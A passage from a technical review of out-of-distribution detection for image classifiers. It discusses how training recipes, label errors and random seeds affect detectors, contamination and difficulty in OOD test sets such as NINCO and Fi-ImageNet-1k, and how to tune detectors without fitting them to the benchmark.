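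Higher accuracy did not always come with worse detection, though, and how a network was trained mattered more than its accuracy. A network trained with AugMix, which combines several distortions of the same photograph, had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 89.7%. One trained with supervised contrastive learning had almost the same accuracy, 77.4%, but an average AUROC of only 79.0%.

### How training can hide unfamiliar images

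Krumpl and colleagues compared the standard network with three more accurate ones, each trained differently, to find out why detection declined. MixUp training blends pairs of photographs and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes the labels to match. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines both with label smoothing and other changes. The table shows the FPR95 of two detectors on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs.

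| Training | Accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

The networks' feature vectors became shorter and varied less from the top of the table to the bottom. With TorchVision 2, the share of features close to zero was more than a hundred times the standard network's. The maximum logits also fell into a narrower range, so their values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

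Label smoothing illustrates how a training method can have this effect. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls further ahead of the others. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class, to 0.9 for example, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss is then lowest when the correct logit leads by

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1/999} \approx 9.1.$$

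A larger lead increases the loss, so training no longer pushes the network to give clear photographs of known classes the very high logits that would distinguish them from unfamiliar images.

ReAct's performance dropped most because the newer training recipes change the pattern of extreme feature values that it clips, so clipping separates familiar from unfamiliar images less well.

GRAM, which compares correlations between features in several layers with the range found in training images, was among the more stable feature-based detectors. Its AUROC was on average 1.7 points lower than with the standard network. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but its results varied widely and were markedly worse with more accurate networks. For networks with standard training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend the detectors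 that lead published benchmarks. For networks with heavily modified training, they prefer GRAM, the nearest-neighbour distance or a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

An estimated 34% of the variation in AUROC came from the type of OOD image and 21% from the particular pairing of network and detector. The network alone accounted for 10% and the detector alone for 7%, so the average result for either one is not a good predictor of how the two will work together.

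A smaller check on four ViTs, also trained only on ImageNet, gave similar results. They were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. This suggests that some ViTs led the 525-network comparison partly because of their training, and perhaps larger pretraining sets, as well as their architecture.

### Why earlier studies found a stronger link

Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier studies varied too many things at once. The ResNets that Vaze and colleagues compared differ mainly in size, and a larger network may be better at both classification and detection. Among the ResNets that Galil and colleagues tested, size alone had a correlation of 0.79 with detection performance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found a negative correlation between accuracy and detection performance on large benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to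 a selection of networks too narrow to show that detection improves with accuracy among less accurate networks.

How closely detection tracks accuracy also depends on the score used. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, many of them trained on partly wrong labels. Accuracy correlated most strongly with detection when confidence was the score. Confidence separated correctly classified familiar images from OOD images well, but it was typically no better than chance at separating misclassified familiar images from OOD ones.

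The overall AUROC is an average of these two abilities. If a network classifies a share $a$ of familiar images correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the two terms compare OOD images with correctly and incorrectly classified familiar images. In Krumpl and colleagues' experiment, confidence averaged 90.7% on the first and 67.7% on the second. If those values stay fixed while accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the overall AUROC rises from 81.5% to 86.1%. The network has become no better at separating either group from OOD images. It simply makes fewer of the mistakes that confidence confuses with them. GRAM averaged 89.7% on both, so a change in accuracy alone would leave its AUROC the same.

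This confusion counts as a fault only under the outlier label. It also doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they measured the two groups separately.

### Equal accuracy, different detection

Label errors can also harm detection without a matching difference in accuracy. When annotators had mislabelled 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the median AUROC across networks and detectors fell by more than 5%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues then compared real annotation errors with the same number of random errors. Accuracy was similar, but the random errors usually harmed detection more, possibly because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images, so the network can learn which images to be unsure about, whereas random errors make it less confident about everything.

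GRAM was the strongest detector in that study when paired with its best network, a ResNet-18, but its AUROC was often below 50% on the two other architectures. Its stability across the 56 versions of ResNet-50 may therefore not carry over to a different kind of network.

Networks trained with the same architecture, data and recipe can differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar images. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The table shows the average AUROC for each of four detectors and the gap between its best and worst runs.

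| Detector | House numbers: average | House numbers: gap | CIFAR-100: average | CIFAR-100: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 85.8% | 3.3 points | 85.9% | 1.3 points |
| Maximum logit | 84.4% | 4.8 points | 87.7% | 1.3 points |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3% | 23.0 points | 63.9% | 21.5 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.8% | 50.0 points | 64.3% | 24.1 points |

On house numbers, the nearest-neighbour score was the best of seven detectors with one seed and the worst with another. The choice of OOD images did not cause this difference, since AUROC changed by only about one point when Szyc and colleagues kept the network fixed and drew different samples from the same OOD set.

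Their explanation is that training fixes the boundaries between classes much more firmly than the arrangement of features within each class. Scores based on logits depend mostly on the boundaries, while distance scores need a model of the features. In this case, the features had about 2,000 dimensions, and the model had to be built from 5,000 images per class.

Scores based on logits are not always stable either. Szyc and colleagues also trained a MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on ten divisions of CIFAR-100 into training and test images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but the AUROC for detecting house numbers by confidence varied by 22.8 points. Four detectors each came first on at least one division.

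These results seem to conflict with Krumpl and colleagues' finding that distance scores are relatively stable. One difference is that ImageNet is far larger than CIFAR-10, which may give distance scores more data to draw on. But Krumpl and colleagues tested only one network per training recipe, so they could not separate a recipe's effect from random variation between training runs. Some of the 21% that they attribute to the pairing of network and detector may be due to chance.

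### Choosing a network

Accuracy is still useful for making a shortlist. A network that often misclassifies familiar images is a poor choice, and very low accuracy usually went with poor detection in these studies. The developer should then test each shortlisted network with each candidate detector on OOD images, since a network or detector that does well in one pairing may not do as well in another.

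If the developer plans to train the network, each pairing needs several training runs, and the spread of the results matters as well as the average. Suppose three runs give AUROCs of 92%, 91% and 72% for one pairing, and 86%, 85% and 84% for another. Both average 85%, but a developer who can train and test only one final network would be safer with the second. Szyc and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training may be impractical for very large networks. In that case the developer can at least test the finished network and treat the result as applying only to that copy.

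The same goes for a downloaded pretrained network. Its weights are fixed, so a test of that copy is enough until someone retrains it. After retraining, the developer should repeat the detection test even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

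## Assembling test images from outside the training classes

To test a detector, most researchers take images of unfamiliar things from public collections. These collections often contain objects from the training classes, vary widely in difficulty, or differ from the training images in ways unrelated to their content. Any of these faults can change which detector appears to be best.

### Known objects in the test images

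For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of eleven sets that researchers use as OOD images for ImageNet-1k classifiers. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed none of the 1,000 known classes, even in the background, and they left out unclear cases. In three of the sets, more than half of the images showed a known class.

The table gives this share, the set's contamination, for eight of the sets. The other columns come from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tested EVA02-L, a large and very accurate ViT, on the full sets and on the images left in the 400-image samples after cleaning. Each FPR95 is for whichever of 21 detectors did best.

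| Test set | Images showing a known class | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
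| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, but FPR95 fell on all eleven sets, and its average dropped from 22.6% to 12.2%. Species looked harder than SSB-hard before cleaning but easier afterwards.

Some contamination comes from overlapping class names. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet-1k has "hay". In other cases a known object is in the image by accident, such as an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky" or a plate next to a table knife. Comparing class names does not catch these objects. One version of Textures leaves out four classes that overlap with ImageNet's, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in about 20% of its images.

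Contamination penalises stronger networks more, because they are more likely to recognise the known object. One test image shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 classified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as a success.

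Suppose a share $c$ of the test images show a known class, and a detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $r$ of the truly unfamiliar ones. The test then reports

$$\text{FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,r,$$

although the tester wants to know $r$. If half of the images are contaminated, a detector with $a = 0.8$ and $r = 0.1$ gets 45%. A detector with $a = 0.3$ and $r = 0.3$ gets 30% and looks better, although it is worse on both kinds of image. A perfect detector, with $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, would get 59.5% on the Places sample.

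Researchers still use these sets. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) includes Places and Textures in its tests, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes SSB-hard as a near-OOD set.

### NINCO and its unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult test set without looking at every image, because automatic filtering would need a detector that already solves the problem the set is meant to pose. They therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species and the rest come from collections of food, household objects and scenes or from new web searches.

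They first rejected any candidate class that fitted a keyword for an ImageNet-1k class. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet's orangutan class, although it has the Latin name of the Bornean species, also includes the keyword "orangutan". They kept the northern elephant seal because it has no external ears and so is not a sea lion. They then inspected every image, with a ViT's five most likely classes on the screen as a reminder of what to look for. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the unknown object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

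Sorting the images into classes shows where a detector fails. The best combination in Bitterwolf and colleagues' study, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals (which it mostly confused with sea lions), 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of doughnuts. The fur seals are hard but not impossible to recognise, since a ViT trained on the ImageNet-21k classes classified 92% of them correctly. They recommend reporting results for every class, partly because the average depends on which classes they chose, and nobody can draw a random sample of everything a network might encounter.

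NINCO comes with the 17 sets of simple synthetic images mentioned earlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these sets unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on software. Each set has 400 images, and a detector fails the test if it accepts more than 10% of them. Some of the images are entirely black, white or grey, as a camera might produce if it broke or something covered the lens.

Detectors that did well on natural photographs often failed these tests. With a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while confidence rejected them all. With the pretrained ViT, the Mahalanobis distance rejected all three kinds, but ViM accepted every white image. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and a variant of that distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. These images belong in a separate pass-or-fail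 check, because a few hundred black images would barely affect an average over thousands of photographs.

### How hard should the images be?

A clean test set can still be too easy, or hard for only one network. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. When Galil and colleagues tested their 525 classifiers on it, every other network did better than the ResNet-50. Images chosen because they fool a particular network are useful for finding its weaknesses but poorly suited to comparing it with others.

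Galil and colleagues instead graded unknown classes separately for each network and detection score:

1. For each unknown class $c$ from ImageNet-21k, they averaged the detection score $S$ over 150 of its images,
$$s(c) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150} S(x_i).$$
A high average means that the network finds the class hard to tell from the known ones.
2. They sorted the classes by this average and formed every possible group of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
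3. They took the easiest group, the hardest group and nine evenly spaced groups in between, which gave severity levels from 0 to 10. They then tested the network on 50 other images from each class.

AUROC fell as severity increased and was close to chance at level 10 for all the networks. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, a known class. All the networks labelled more than half the viceroys as monarchs. But most classes reached every level for at least one network, so difficulty depends heavily on the network.

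The advantage of one score over another can also depend on severity. The ODIN score is the confidence computed after softening the softmax and slightly altering the image. On the ViT that led the comparison, replacing plain confidence with ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10. Some other networks did worse with ODIN as severity rose. A tester who expects close look-alikes should therefore compare scores on such images.

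The result at level 10 probably exaggerates the difficulty. Galil and colleagues filtered out unsuitable classes but did not filter individual images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 38.2% of the images they checked from this collection. If photographs of an unknown class often contain a known object, the network will tend to be confident about them, and the sorting will move that class towards level 10.

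*OpenOOD v1.5* uses a simpler division into two fixed groups. For ImageNet-1k, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. For CIFAR-10, the division is based on image content, as described earlier. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so the OpenOOD researchers labeled the sets on which detectors did worse as near-OOD.

Contamination could therefore put a set in the near-OOD group, since known objects make a set look harder. SSB-hard would probably belong there anyway, because its cleaned sample had an FPR95 of 24.0% in the tests of EVA02-L, compared with 16.9% for NINCO. But the 49,000 images in SSB-hard still contain many known objects, so a near-OOD average that includes it understates how well detectors work.

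### New classes or a new style?

A detector can also do well on a test set for the wrong reason. If all the known images come from one source and all the unknown ones from another, the detector may separate them by differences in framing, lighting or image processing. It might then miss an unknown object photographed in the same way as the known ones.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this cue by taking unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected in the same way as those of ImageNet-1k. They excluded any class that contained a known class or fell within one. They also excluded all living things, because WordNet, which supplies the class names, groups them inconsistently. For example, it does not record that cattle are herbivores, so a "herbivore" class could contain cattle without anyone noticing. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes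 that people can tell apart from the known ones, and six more removing mislabelled images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for some of them, including ASH-B, a later method that, like ReAct, reshapes the features. The first two columns of results compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with images of unknown classes. The last compares drawings, paintings and other renditions of known classes with images of the unknown classes in ImageNet-OOD.

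| Score | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, the maximum logit, ViM and ASH-B beat confidence by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 percentage points. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit was 0.7 points ahead, ViM was level and ASH-B was 0.3 points behind. Every score in the last column is below 50%, so the detector usually rated a painting of a known animal as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown object, although confidence was affected least.

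The gains could be smaller on ImageNet-OOD because it is harder than OpenImage-O, rather than because of style. To check this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1k image. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct still flagged renditions of known classes more readily than photographs of unknown classes.

A photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. Confidence and the three newer scores all ranked the original photograph above at least 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But the zoomed-in version's ViM and ReAct scores were higher than those of only about 61% of them.

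They also ran the detectors on untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. The scores still tended to separate blurred and noisy photographs from ordinary ones, with blurred images scored as less familiar and noisy ones as more familiar. On ImageNet-OOD, the detectors stayed near chance, as expected for untrained networks. A detector can therefore respond partly to low-level image statistics rather than to anything the network has learned.

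The maximum logit's small lead over confidence came from ranking misclassified ImageNet photographs higher, not from detecting more unknown objects. The two scores ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. Ranking misclassified photographs higher counts as an improvement under the outlier label but as a fault under the failure label.

These results cover only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k, and the test has no animals or plants, which are among the hardest unknown classes. They don't rule out real gains from newer scores on other networks.

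### Unknown classes inside ImageNet itself

Fi-ImageNet-1k, which Rozumnyi and colleagues published in September 2026, takes its unknown images from the same source as the known ones and does not exclude animals. These unknown images come from the ImageNet-1k validation set, where they were mislabeled for more than a decade.

The candidates came from a large relabelling project. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, went through all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They could not assign 2,597 images to any known class, and Rozumnyi and colleagues checked each of these in three stages:

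1. Two trained annotators independently judged the image to be OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call it OOD, an annotator had to name the object and find no known class anywhere in the picture. Each annotator saw a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search and the original label. They also compared the image with the known classes it most resembled and with those that people often confuse with the original label.
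2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them to review the image. Unless all three agreed, they marked it ambiguous and left it out.

This produced 655 OOD images from 522 classes. Another 962 images showed a known class, and 980 were ambiguous. The relabelling project had marked 474 of the candidates as showing no ImageNet class, but only 205 of those were accepted as OOD and 197 contained a known object, so one careful labelling pass is evidently not enough to rule out known classes.

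Some of the 655 images show close relatives of a known class, such as a tayra originally labeled "weasel" or a concert tuba labeled "French horn". Others have little in common with their old label, such as a cloudy sky labeled "wool".

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of 30 classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, and every combination performed poorly on these images. The lowest FPR95, 64.4%, came from combining relative Mahalanobis++ with DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters that learned its features without labels. Relative Mahalanobis++ subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. The lowest FPR95 for a ResNet-50 was 80.2%.

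The choice of score made less difference than on the usual test sets. Averaged over the eight networks the study examines most closely, FPR95 was 78.4% for confidence, 73.3% for energy and 72.1% for Mahalanobis++. In Müller and Hein's comparison on five other sets, Mahalanobis++ led confidence by almost 18 points. The two comparisons used different networks, but the smaller gap here is consistent with some of that lead coming from differences between image sources or from easier classes.

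Vision-language models did better, but only with a suitable list of negative names. The table shows the FPR95 for SigLIP2-g, the best of the eight models tested, and the average for all eight. Every row except the first and third uses the NegLabel score described earlier.

| Names available to the detector | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known classes only (best of seven scores) | 71.8% | 77.8% |
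| Known classes and 5,000 distant names from WordNet | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Known classes and 500 categories from a language model (EOE) | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| Known classes and about 20 look-alikes for each, from GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| Known classes, look-alikes and WordNet names | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| Known classes and the correct names of the test images | 6.0% | 13.8% |

The paper's abstract states that no combination of classifier and detector gets below 51%. SigLIP2-g with NegLabel and GPT-5.4's look-alike names has the lowest figure, at 51.3%, or 51.2% with the WordNet names added. Every conventional classifier is more than 13 points higher.

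The last row shows that SigLIP2-g's features contain enough information to separate nearly all of these images from the known classes, and that only the right name is missing. It is not a usable detector, because it requires knowing in advance what the unknown objects are. Look-alike names are not always the best choice. For the iNaturalist plants, the average FPR95 was 1.2% with WordNet names and 40.4% with look-alikes.

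Fi-ImageNet-1k is far harder than NINCO. With EVA02-L and the best detector for each set, FPR95 was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 16.9% on NINCO, and AUROC was 84.2% and 96.7%. The small number of images cannot explain this. If a detector accepts a share $p$ of unfamiliar images, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ independent images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or 1.9 points for $p = 0.65$ and $n = 655$. That is tiny beside a gap of 48 points. It is too large, though, to settle which detector is best, since the top two were never more than 2.8 points apart on any of the eight networks.

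### Are these images unfairly hard?

People once mistook every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k for an example of a known class. One might object that it is unfair to penalize a network for making the same mistake.

However, the people who accepted these images had an easier task than the network, and one that suggested the answer. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class name and asked people to confirm that the results matched it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a task of this kind, in which annotators see a grid of 48 images with a single label and select those that contain the object. Someone looking for weasels in such a grid may well accept a tayra without considering what else it could be, so their acceptance is weak evidence that the two animals are hard to tell apart. The checkers also left out every image they could not identify, and SigLIP2-g's 6.0% with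 the correct names confirms that most of the rest can be told apart.

The close relatives do not account for all of the difficulty either. Rozumnyi and colleagues classed 358 of the images as near siblings of their original label and 297 as ordinary. With MCM, which uses only the known class names, the eight vision-language models averaged an FPR95 of 83.1% on the siblings and 75.6% on the ordinary images, compared with 60.9% on NINCO.

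A more serious worry is that the training set may contain the same mistakes. If some of ImageNet's training photographs show tayras with the label "weasel", the network has learned to accept tayras, and the test counts this as an error. Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set, so nobody knows how common such training errors are. They can't fully explain the poor results, because the vision-language models never trained on ImageNet's labels and still did badly with the known names alone. But a developer who finds such errors should correct the training labels before looking for a better detector.

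The objection is right that these images are a selection of hard cases, so an FPR95 of 65% does not predict how often a network will accept unfamiliar objects in general. Results on NINCO don't predict that either, since its makers also chose difficult classes. Fi-ImageNet-1k is useful for testing how a network handles unknown objects that closely resemble a training class and appear in the same style of image.

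### Building a test set for one's own application

Public image sets are of limited use for testing a specialised network, such as one that sorts almonds or identifies deer. *ICONIC-444* (2026) provides a good model for a specialised test. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger used an industrial sorting machine to photograph more than 3.1 million small objects in 444 classes, mostly foods, and trained networks on four sorting tasks. They used other foods as near-OOD images and non-food items such as glass and stones as far-OOD images, all photographed with the same camera against the same blue background. They also added public photographs of unrelated subjects and 25 kinds of synthetic image, such as simulated camera faults.

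GRAM, the score based on correlations between features, was the best detector in their tests. It accepted practically none of the public photographs and 0.4% of the synthetic images, but it accepted 19.8% of the non-food items and 35.7% of the other foods. On one network trained to sort almonds, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets. A test using only the public photographs would have missed these failures.

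The following procedure combines these lessons, using the wildlife survey from earlier as an example. The survey team now wants its cameras to flag species missing from its list.

1. **Define the known classes.** Write down what each one includes, with the borderline cases. If the list says "deer", someone must decide whether a reindeer counts. Decide also what the system should do when a known and an unknown animal appear together, since NINCO's rule of excluding such images may not suit the survey.
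2. **List what might turn up.** Ask the people who work at the site, and look through old photographs that nobody could classify. A language model can suggest look-alikes for each known class, as GPT-5.4 did for Fi-ImageNet-1k. Include less similar things too, such as livestock, hikers and vehicles.
3. **Use the same cameras.** Collect known and unknown animals from the same places, seasons and times of day, so that the background does not reveal which is which. If a species is too rare to photograph on site, keep downloaded pictures of it in a separate group. New photographs have a further advantage, which Krumpl and colleagues point out for their own images: a pretrained network is unlikely to have seen them, whereas it may have trained on the ImageNet-21k classes in a public test set.
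4. **Add known animals in unusual conditions.** Photographs of deer in fog or from a new camera show whether the detector is reacting to the animal or to the picture. Score them separately from the unknown species.
5. **Have two people check every image.** Show them the network's most likely classes and examples of the closest known species, and let them discuss disagreements with a third person. Set ambiguous images aside. Check the known images in the same way, since wrong labels there distort the threshold. A language model can help but should not decide alone. In difficult cases where GPT-4o disagreed with Volkov and colleagues' annotators, they accepted its suggestion about half the time.
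6. **Collect enough images of each important class.** By the formula above, 100 independent images give a 95% margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, and 400 images give about 5. Twenty frames of the same fox walking past are not 20 independent images.
7. **Report each group separately.** Give results for look-alikes, for less similar objects and for each important species. Run black, white, grey and badly blurred frames as pass-or-fail tests.
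8. **Expect to revise the set.** Volkov and colleagues trained their annotators and wrote guidelines in advance, but still had to change the class definitions repeatedly as new cases came up, and then went back over images they had already labelled. Whenever a detector makes a surprising mistake, look at the image before counting it. The detector may have found a deer that both checkers missed.

Before running any detector, the survey should also set aside some of the unknown species for adjusting the detector's settings and keep the rest for the final test. OpenOOD sets aside part of OpenImage-O for the same purpose.

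## Tuning a detector without fitting it to the benchmark

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as ReAct's ceiling or the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour score. Developers usually try several values on a mixture of familiar and OOD images, then test the detector on other images from the same datasets. This shows that the detector has not just memorised the tuning images, but it may still have learned to recognise the OOD dataset used for tuning. That does not help in use, where unfamiliar images come from sources that nobody tuned on. For example, the feature directions that Li and colleagues chose using ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

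Networks recognise datasets easily. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to tell which of three large web collections a photograph came from. Their main network classified 84.7% of new photographs correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, while people averaged 45.4%.

Some of the clues are unrelated to what the photographs show. The collections differ in their original image sizes, and Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that resizing every image to a common size leaves traces. When they shrank all the images to 112 pixels square and then enlarged them to 224, the accuracy of three networks fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. A detector tuned on one OOD dataset could rely on such traces, or on the dataset's usual subjects.

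### OD-test

Several early detectors, including ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector, had settings chosen with OOD images from the test datasets, according to *OpenOOD v1.5*. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a stricter procedure called OD-test, which uses three datasets instead of two:

1. Choose a familiar dataset and train the network on its training images.
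2. Choose one OOD dataset for tuning. Find the settings and threshold that best separate it from the familiar validation images.
3. Test the resulting rule on familiar test images and a different OOD dataset.
4. Repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets and average the accuracy. Familiar and OOD images count equally, so guessing gives 50%.

Shafaei and colleagues compared the results from 308 such triplets with those from 46 ordinary pairs. The most striking failure was a network trained directly to separate the familiar dataset from the tuning dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from a third. The methods that could adapt most to the tuning images generally lost the most accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but even its average accuracy was below 80%.

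These results come from older networks and mostly small images. Part of the drop may come from the threshold, which OD-test chooses using OOD images. Developers now usually choose it using only familiar images, so that the detector accepts 95% of them, as Kim and Yoon (2026) describe in *MahaVar*.

Researchers who train classifiers to work in new conditions have a similar rule. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls choosing a model with data from the test conditions "oracle" selection, and describes an alternative that holds out each set of training conditions in turn.

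### How much of the gain survives

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector's AUROC depends on tuning it with images from the test dataset. When the test dataset is Textures, for example, the usual protocol fits the detector to ImageNet images and half of Textures. The hold-out protocol fits it to the same ImageNet images and half of each of the other OOD datasets. Both protocols test it on the other half of Textures and a separate set of ImageNet images.

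Let $w(t)$ be the AUROC on dataset $t$ under the usual protocol, $h(t)$ the AUROC under the hold-out protocol, and $T$ the collection of OOD datasets. Lee and Kang define inflation as the average difference:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl(w(t)-h(t)\bigr).$$

They tested 11 public ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets, and six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times, on six. Their fits ranged from choosing one constant to training a neural network. The constant belongs to MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's extension of Mahalanobis++. If $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's normalised features to the mean of class $c$, the score is

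$$S_{\text{MahaVar}}(x) = -\min_c d_c + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c(d_c).$$

A familiar image is usually close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances vary more than those of an unfamiliar image. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much this variance counts. As a baseline, Lee and Kang devised VarRatio, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of the same two quantities and needs no constant.

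The larger fits took as input either 13 summary scores, such as the energy and the gap between the two highest logits, or the whole feature vector. A linear fit gives each input a weight, while the neural networks can combine inputs nonlinearly. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

| What is fitted | Parameters (ImageNet) | ImageNet: usual | ImageNet: held out | CIFAR-100: usual | CIFAR-100: held out |
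| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| $\alpha$, chosen on the test dataset's other half | 1 | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 summary scores, linear | 13 | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| 13 summary scores, neural network | about 140,000 | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| All features, linear | about 1,000 | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
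| All features, neural network | about 660,000 | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit to all the features beats VarRatio by 9.8 points under the usual protocol, but by only 2.5 points when tested on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, it beats VarRatio by 13.7 points under the usual protocol but does worse by 6.1 points on an unseen dataset, so a developer who trusted that protocol would replace a detector that needs no tuning with a worse one.

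The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. For the same linear fit, FPR95 rises from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100. VarRatio's FPR95 is 41.7% on ImageNet and 72.7% on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, both linear fits in the table beat VarRatio on datasets they were not fitted to. The hold-out test is useful partly because it can identify such gains. Lee and Kang write that every fit larger than a single constant fails, which is right about the reported numbers but understates how well some of the detectors perform.

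### The constant that did not inflate

OpenOOD provides separate OOD images for choosing settings, with 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet networks and 1,000 images from 20 classes of TinyImageNet for CIFAR networks. Under the benchmark's rules, these images must share no classes with the OOD test images. But the test sets include other images from OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet, so the tuning images and some of the test images have a common source.

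Lee and Kang checked whether this matters for MahaVar's constant, $\alpha$. They chose $\alpha$ on half of the dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation, then tested it on all the benchmark's OOD datasets. The average AUROC on ImageNet was 89.40%, compared with 89.41% when they chose $\alpha$ with the test dataset held out. The figures for CIFAR-100 were 80.74% and 80.73%. Choosing one constant in this way therefore caused no inflation on average, and no ImageNet network's AUROC changed by more than 0.28 points.

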